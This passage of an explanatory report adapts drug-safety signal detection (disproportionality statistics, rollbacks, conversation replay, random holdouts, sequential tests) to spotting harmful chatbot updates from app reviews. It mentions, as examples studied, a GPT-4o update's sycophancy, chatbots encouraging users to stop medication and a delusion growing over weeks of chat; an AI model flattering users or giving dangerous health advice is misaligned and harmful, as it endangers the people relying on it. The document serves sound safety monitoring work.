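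Those 16 cases came from eight countries, so a single clinic or lawsuit could not have produced them all. In 15, montelukast was the only drug the reporter suspected. The reaction went away in four patients after they stopped taking montelukast, and it came back in two of them when they started again. Few explanations other than the drug fit that sequence, and the evidence would be just as convincing if VigiBase held thousands of photosensitivity reports on other drugs.

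Software companies also find that the number of reports is an imperfect guide to how serious a fault is. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 509 faults that users of the Chinese app WeChat and its related services had reported within a year. More serious faults generally drew more feedback, but one in the second most serious of five classes drew only 15 messages, while one in the least serious class drew 10,500. Neither an angry tone nor a long message was a good sign of a serious fault.

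A chatbot team should never close a case just because the PRR is low. If four reviewers in different countries quote the same dangerous answer about the same medicine, the case deserves investigation even at a PRR of 0.8. Most reviews won't quote the chatbot's answer, but a developer can reply to the reviewer and ask for the conversation. Outsiders can look for screenshots on social media.

### Withdrawing and restoring a model

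A dechallenge on its own is weak evidence, because many symptoms go away without any change of treatment. A rechallenge is much stronger evidence, but doctors can rarely justify restarting a drug that may have seriously harmed a patient just to test whether it did. Software offers safer ways to get similar evidence.

| Check | What the team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores the earlier model for everyone and watches whether complaints fall | Anything else that changes that week affects the result |
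| Replay | Runs the reported conversations on the old and new models | It reveals what the chatbot writes, but not what happens to people |
| Random holdout | Keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old version | Only the company can do it |

A rollback protects users, so a company should not delay one to gather better evidence. But complaints may fall afterwards because news coverage has ended, as it probably would have in the weeks after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Withdrawing a model can also upset people who had grown attached to it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, including the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and initially removed GPT-4o in August 2025. That week, 1,332 posts complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations, and at least 406 of them (30 percent)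 involved emotional support or attachment. Total harm complaints may therefore rise after a rollback, so an analyst should track the specific complaint that led to it.

### Replaying conversations

Replaying a conversation works like a rechallenge, in which a patient takes a drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but it puts nobody at risk. The team sends the same messages to the old and updated models, with the same system prompt and stored information about the user. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer then grades them. In April 2025, for instance, users complained online that the updated GPT-4o encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Sending one of the conversations they complained about to each model 50 times would show whether the update had made that answer more common.

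Choosing only conversations that went wrong on the new model makes the comparison unfair, because every model has its own weaknesses. In the invented example below, the team replays 100 conversations from complaints about each version.

| Conversations taken from | Dangerous answers, old model | Dangerous answers, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the old version | 30% | 10% |
| Complaints about the new version | 10% | 30% |

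Across the old and new complaints together, each model answers dangerously 20 percent of the time, but anyone who replayed only the new complaints would conclude that the update had tripled the danger. A random sample of ordinary conversations would be even better than using both sets, if users have given the company permission to use them.

Long conversations are harder to replay. If a delusion grew over two weeks, each of the user's messages responded to what the old model had just written, so the conversation would have gone differently with a new model. The team can keep the history fixed up to a certain point and compare only the next answer, but this will not show whether the delusion would have grown that far with the new model.

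### Keeping a random group on the old version

A company that randomly assigns users to the old or new model has better causal evidence than any analysis of reviews can provide. Random assignment avoids most of the distortions that a review analyst has to correct one by one.

The company can also measure harm without waiting for complaints. In an invented example, a million users have one conversation a day each, and half of them get the new model. An automated check, whose results people verify, finds dangerous health advice in one of every 10,000 conversations with the old model and three of every 10,000 with the new one. After one day, there are 50 cases with the old model and 150 with the new one, a ratio of 3.0 with an interval from 2.2 to 4.1. A holdout of 1 percent of users on the old model would also work, but more slowly, because that group would produce only one case a day.

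A randomised test can only show how an update changed the things the company measures, and OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy. Reviews can help the company decide what to measure, because they describe problems nobody thought to test for. They may also mention consequences that never appear in the chat, such as a missed dose or a broken friendship. Outsiders can read reviews without the company's permission, which matters when the company has reasons not to look for problems.

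### How quickly an alert arrives

A team needs three figures to judge its monitoring. Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful updates that trigger an alert. The number of false alerts per week determines how much checking the team has to do. Time to detection is how long a harmful update is live before the alert arrives.

Suppose harm complaints usually make up 0.4 percent of reviews and an update triples that to 1.2 percent. After 670 reviews, there would be about 8 complaints, compared with 2.7 expected at the usual rate. By the approximation used earlier, IC025 would be 0.2, just enough for an alert. The actual number of complaints varies by chance, so an analyst who checked once at that point would have a 55 percent probability of seeing an alert. Raising the probability to 90 percent takes about 1,500 reviews.

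Smaller increases take much longer to detect. Detecting a doubling typically takes 13 complaints in about 1,600 reviews, and detecting a 50 percent increase takes 34 in about 5,700. The next table shows how long it takes to reach these numbers, which give roughly even odds of an alert.

| Reviews of the new version per day | Complaints triple | Complaints double | Complaints rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
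| 1,000 | 16 hours | 1.6 days | 6 days |
| 100 | 1 week | 16 days | 8 weeks |
| 20 | 5 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 months |

These are minimum times, because they leave out the store's delay in publishing reviews and the time people take to notice that something has harmed them. They also assume everyone has the new version on the first day.

An app that gets 100 reviews a day and releases an update every two weeks collects only 1,400 reviews of each version. The expected number of complaints is 5.6, and an alert requires 12. If the team checks once, at the end of the two weeks, the probabilities are as follows.

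| True change in harm complaints | Average number of complaints | Probability of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.2% |
| Rise by half | 8.4 | 14% |
| Double | 11.2 | 44% |
| Triple | 16.8 | 91% |

Dividing the complaints into specific kinds makes increases much harder to detect. If the 5.6 complaints were spread evenly over 20 kinds, each kind would have an expected count of 0.28. Three complaints of one kind would trigger an alert, but if the rate of that kind tripled, the chance of getting at least three would be only 5 percent. Even a tenfold increase would be missed about half the time. For an app this size, the counts are useful mainly for harm complaints as a whole, and detecting a rise in a specific kind depends on people reading the reviews.

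Chance would cause few false alerts in this example, about 1.5 a year across all 20 kinds and 26 versions, or 0.03 a week. Checking every day would add more. News stories, login failures and changes in who writes reviews will probably cause many more false alerts. The team can't calculate how many with a formula, but it can find out by recording every alert and what it concluded after investigating.

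### Testing against known answers

Drug researchers measure sensitivity with reference sets, which are lists of drug-event pairs that experts consider real side effects or unrelated. In the tests described earlier, the ordinary IC detected only about half of the reactions on drug labels, and just 13.6 percent of the alerts from a strict ROR rule matched a known side effect.

Performance also varies with the data. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* summarises a study that tried several methods on databases belonging to national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. No method was consistently best, and finding more real side effects often meant that a larger share of alerts were false. Precision also declined the longer drugs had been on the market. Results from one database therefore don't reliably predict how well a method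 will work on another, and they are even less reliable for app reviews.

Nobody has compiled a list of chatbot updates known to be harmful or harmless. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would belong on it, and perhaps Replika's selfie features, but two cases are far too few to measure sensitivity. Until more are known, a team could add invented complaints to a copy of its old reviews. It might choose 20 past versions that seem harmless, add enough complaints to 10 of them to triple the share of reviews that contain one, and count how many alerts appear and how soon. People who do not know the classifier's prompt should write the complaints, so that the test also covers wording the classifier has not seen. The test would not show whether real users would have complained.

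The team could build a more realistic list by replaying a fixed set of conversations on many past models and marking the updates after which dangerous answers became more common. It has to do this without looking at the alerts. If it marked an update as harmful only after investigating an alert, the list would leave out the harms that monitoring missed.

### Methods built for app reviews

For years, software researchers have searched app reviews for sudden new complaints, usually about bugs. Their tools offer some practical lessons and show how much measured accuracy depends on the list of correct answers used to test them.

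In *Online App Review Analysis for Identifying Emerging Issues*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2018) introduced IDEA, a tool that sorts the words in each version's reviews into a fixed number of topics (10 in their tests) and flags a topic when its words change more than usual from one version to the next. They tested it on 164,026 reviews of 89 versions of six apps, including YouTube and eBay. They checked the flagged issues against the developers' public lists of changes, assuming that a real problem in one version would appear among the fixes in the next. About 60 percent matched an item on those lists.

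The change lists were incomplete. IDEA flagged battery drain in YouTube's iPhone app, which counted as a mistake because the next list did not mention it, although posts about the battery rose sharply on YouTube's own forum. The reported recall, also 60 percent, counts an item on a change list as found if it matches any topic, including topics that IDEA did not flag, so it does not measure how many new problems would have triggered an alert. Change lists would be even less suitable for chatbot harms, since few companies will disclose in them that a chatbot had been giving harmful advice, such as telling people to skip their tablets.

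Tencent, the company behind WeChat, then tried IDEA on its own app and found that it was slow and gave different results each time. *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its replacement, DIVER, which looks for combinations of words, such as "video" and "sound". For each combination, DIVER calculates the share of a version's reviews that contain it on a given day after release. It compares that share with those of earlier versions on the same day after release, and with those of earlier days for the same version. DIVER flags a combination only if it stands out by more than 1.2 standard deviations in both comparisons. Comparing versions at the same age corrects for late complaints, as recommended earlier for harms.

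DIVER helped developers find 18 new problems in WeChat in January 2018. In a test on 181,679 reviews from early that year, two thirds of its alerts were correct and it missed none of the 18 problems on the developers' list. But the developers had compiled that list partly with DIVER's help, so the test could not count problems that both they and DIVER had missed. Half of DIVER's errors came from reviews that gave the developers nothing to act on, such as complaints that strangers nearby had not answered a greeting. On the same reviews, 37 percent of IDEA's alerts were correct, compared with 60 percent in IDEA's own test.

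One of the examples shows why a complaint's share of feedback can reveal a problem before the number of complaints does. A test version of WeChat came out on 30 June 2017 with a fault that silenced some messages. The next day, only 10 users complained about it, but they accounted for over 30 percent of the feedback on that version. Developers did not notice until 7 July, two days after the public release. By then, complaints about sound had risen from about 1,000 to more than 2,000 a day. DIVER did not yet exist, but its rule would have caught the fault on 1 July.

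A third tool, MERIT, also accounts for whether people write favourably or unfavourably about each topic. *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (2020) reports a precision of 81.4 percent, a recall of 81.2 percent, and a combined score 22.3 percent higher than IDEA's.

These tools can find problems that are missing from a vocabulary of harms, but they work best when many people use similar words. A harm that appears in 1.2 percent of reviews could easily go unnoticed in one of IDEA's 10 topics. DIVER's threshold is also loose. If shares followed a normal distribution, about 12 percent of unchanged word combinations would exceed 1.2 standard deviations in either comparison by chance. A chatbot team could run such a tool alongside the IC to find harms that the team's vocabulary leaves out.

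Since 2025, researchers have turned to language models to analyze reviews. *Beyond Stars* (2025) describes a system that automatically adjusts its prompt to each app's vocabulary. That should help it interpret reviews, but changing the prompt between versions could cause false alerts, as in the earlier example of a new classifier. *Bridging User Feedback and System Diagnosis* (2025) is about reproducing mobile performance problems from reviews, which is similar to replaying a conversation with a chatbot.

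Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that a classifier trained on old reviews can work on new ones. They compared feedback on eight versions of each of six WeChat services and found that the mix of topics hardly changed. However, a topic that makes up 1 percent of the feedback could triple without changing the mix much. They also found that only 11 to 67 percent of the feedback, depending on the service, reported a fault, even though users submitted it through a form meant for problems.

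### Tests that update with every report

The MaxSPRT, described earlier, needs a maximum length chosen in advance, but newer sequential tests do not. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses these newer tests to find groups that appear in harm reports more often than their share of the exposed population would suggest. One of its tests works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong.

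The same test could compare two app versions. In an invented example, a random half of users have the new version. The analyst starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and multiplies it after each harm complaint by

1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*).

Here *x* is 1 if the complaint comes from the new version and 0 if it comes from the old one, and *μ* is the new version's share of users, 0.5. The analyst chooses *β*, the excess to tolerate, and *λ*, the size of the bet. With both set to 1, the money grows by half when a complaint comes from the new version and shrinks by half when it comes from the old one. If the update changed nothing, both outcomes are equally likely and the money stays level on average. The probability that it reaches 20 dollars is then at most 5 percent, however long the analyst keeps betting.

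If the update tripled the risk, about three quarters of complaints would come from the new version. After 24 complaints, 18 from the new version and 6 from the old, the analyst would have 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 23 dollars, which is enough for an alert. At the earlier rate of 40 complaints per million users every four weeks, those 24 complaints would arrive in about eight days.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of heart muscle inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports (22 February to 20 April 2021), depending on the test and on how large an excess the researchers required. The test that needed only 34 reports has an error rate that is only approximately correct, and the stricter tests needed at least 61. The researchers already knew which reaction to look for, so the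 result shows how fast the tests are once someone suspects a particular harm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues give a formula that allows for differences in how readily groups report harm. If a group has at least *β* times its expected share of reports, and is at most *b* times as likely as average to report a given harm, then its risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports that is at most 25 percent more likely than average to report a harm has at least 1.4 times the average risk. When the groups are users of different app versions, *b* could be large for the latest version after a headline blames the update.

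The r/ChatGPT study applies a similar test to 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. It checks whether the share of posts about a topic has risen more than 5 percent above its earlier level. For posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, the test would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o and well before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. The analyst can also restart the test at each known release, which would suit version monitoring.

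The definition of the topic mattered more than the statistics. When the researchers used a therapy category derived from posts up to March 2023, the test never gave an alert. With a good category, tracking more topics at once usually delayed the alert by only a few weeks. The alert also concerned a kind of use rather than a harm. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20 percent told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of posts overall.

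### What to publish

Published drug analyses often leave out information readers need to check them. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which more than 75 percent of studies omitted essential details, such as the threshold for an alert or the comparison group. Another review estimated that over 66 percent overstated their findings, for example by claiming causation or calculating risks from reports alone.

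To improve reporting, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist called READUS-PV, which has 14 items for an article and four for its abstract. The next table adapts its main requirements to chatbot reviews.

| Part of the article | What to include for chatbot reviews |
|---|---|
| Title | That the data are app reviews, and from which store |
| Background | What people already know about the harm, and why reviews could add to it |
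| Methods: data | Dates, languages, removal of duplicates, and how the analyst assigned app and model versions |
| Methods: complaints | Definitions, the classifier's model and prompt, and its measured precision and recall |
| Methods: comparison | The background, the alert rule, the number of comparisons and any further analyses, with reasons |
| Methods: case review | Whether anyone read the complaints, and how |
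| Results | All results, including harms with no alert, and a diagram of how many reviews each step removed |
| Discussion | Other evidence, specific biases and what the team did about them |
| Declarations | Code, data, software versions and any plan registered in advance |

An analysis that follows the checklist is easier to judge but not necessarily correct. As of April 2025, nobody had tested whether the checklist reduces false alarms. The experts who wrote it agreed that a disproportionality analysis has little value without case review or context. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* questions whether researchers should publish unverified signals. It proposes that regulators lead an effort to set standards for checking and sharing signals, because a false alarm could influence patients and doctors.

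The same concern applies to chatbots, since a frightening headline can distort the next month's reviews. But outsiders usually cannot verify an alert themselves, and waiting for the company to do so could leave a dangerous model in use. They could send the complaints to the company at once, give it a few days to replay the conversations, and publish the alert with whatever answer they received. In a fair summary for version 8.2, they would report that harm complaints made up 1.2 percent of its reviews, compared with 0.4 percent for earlier versions, that the ratio fell to 1.5 when version 8.2 was compared with the previous version alone, and that the cause was still unknown.
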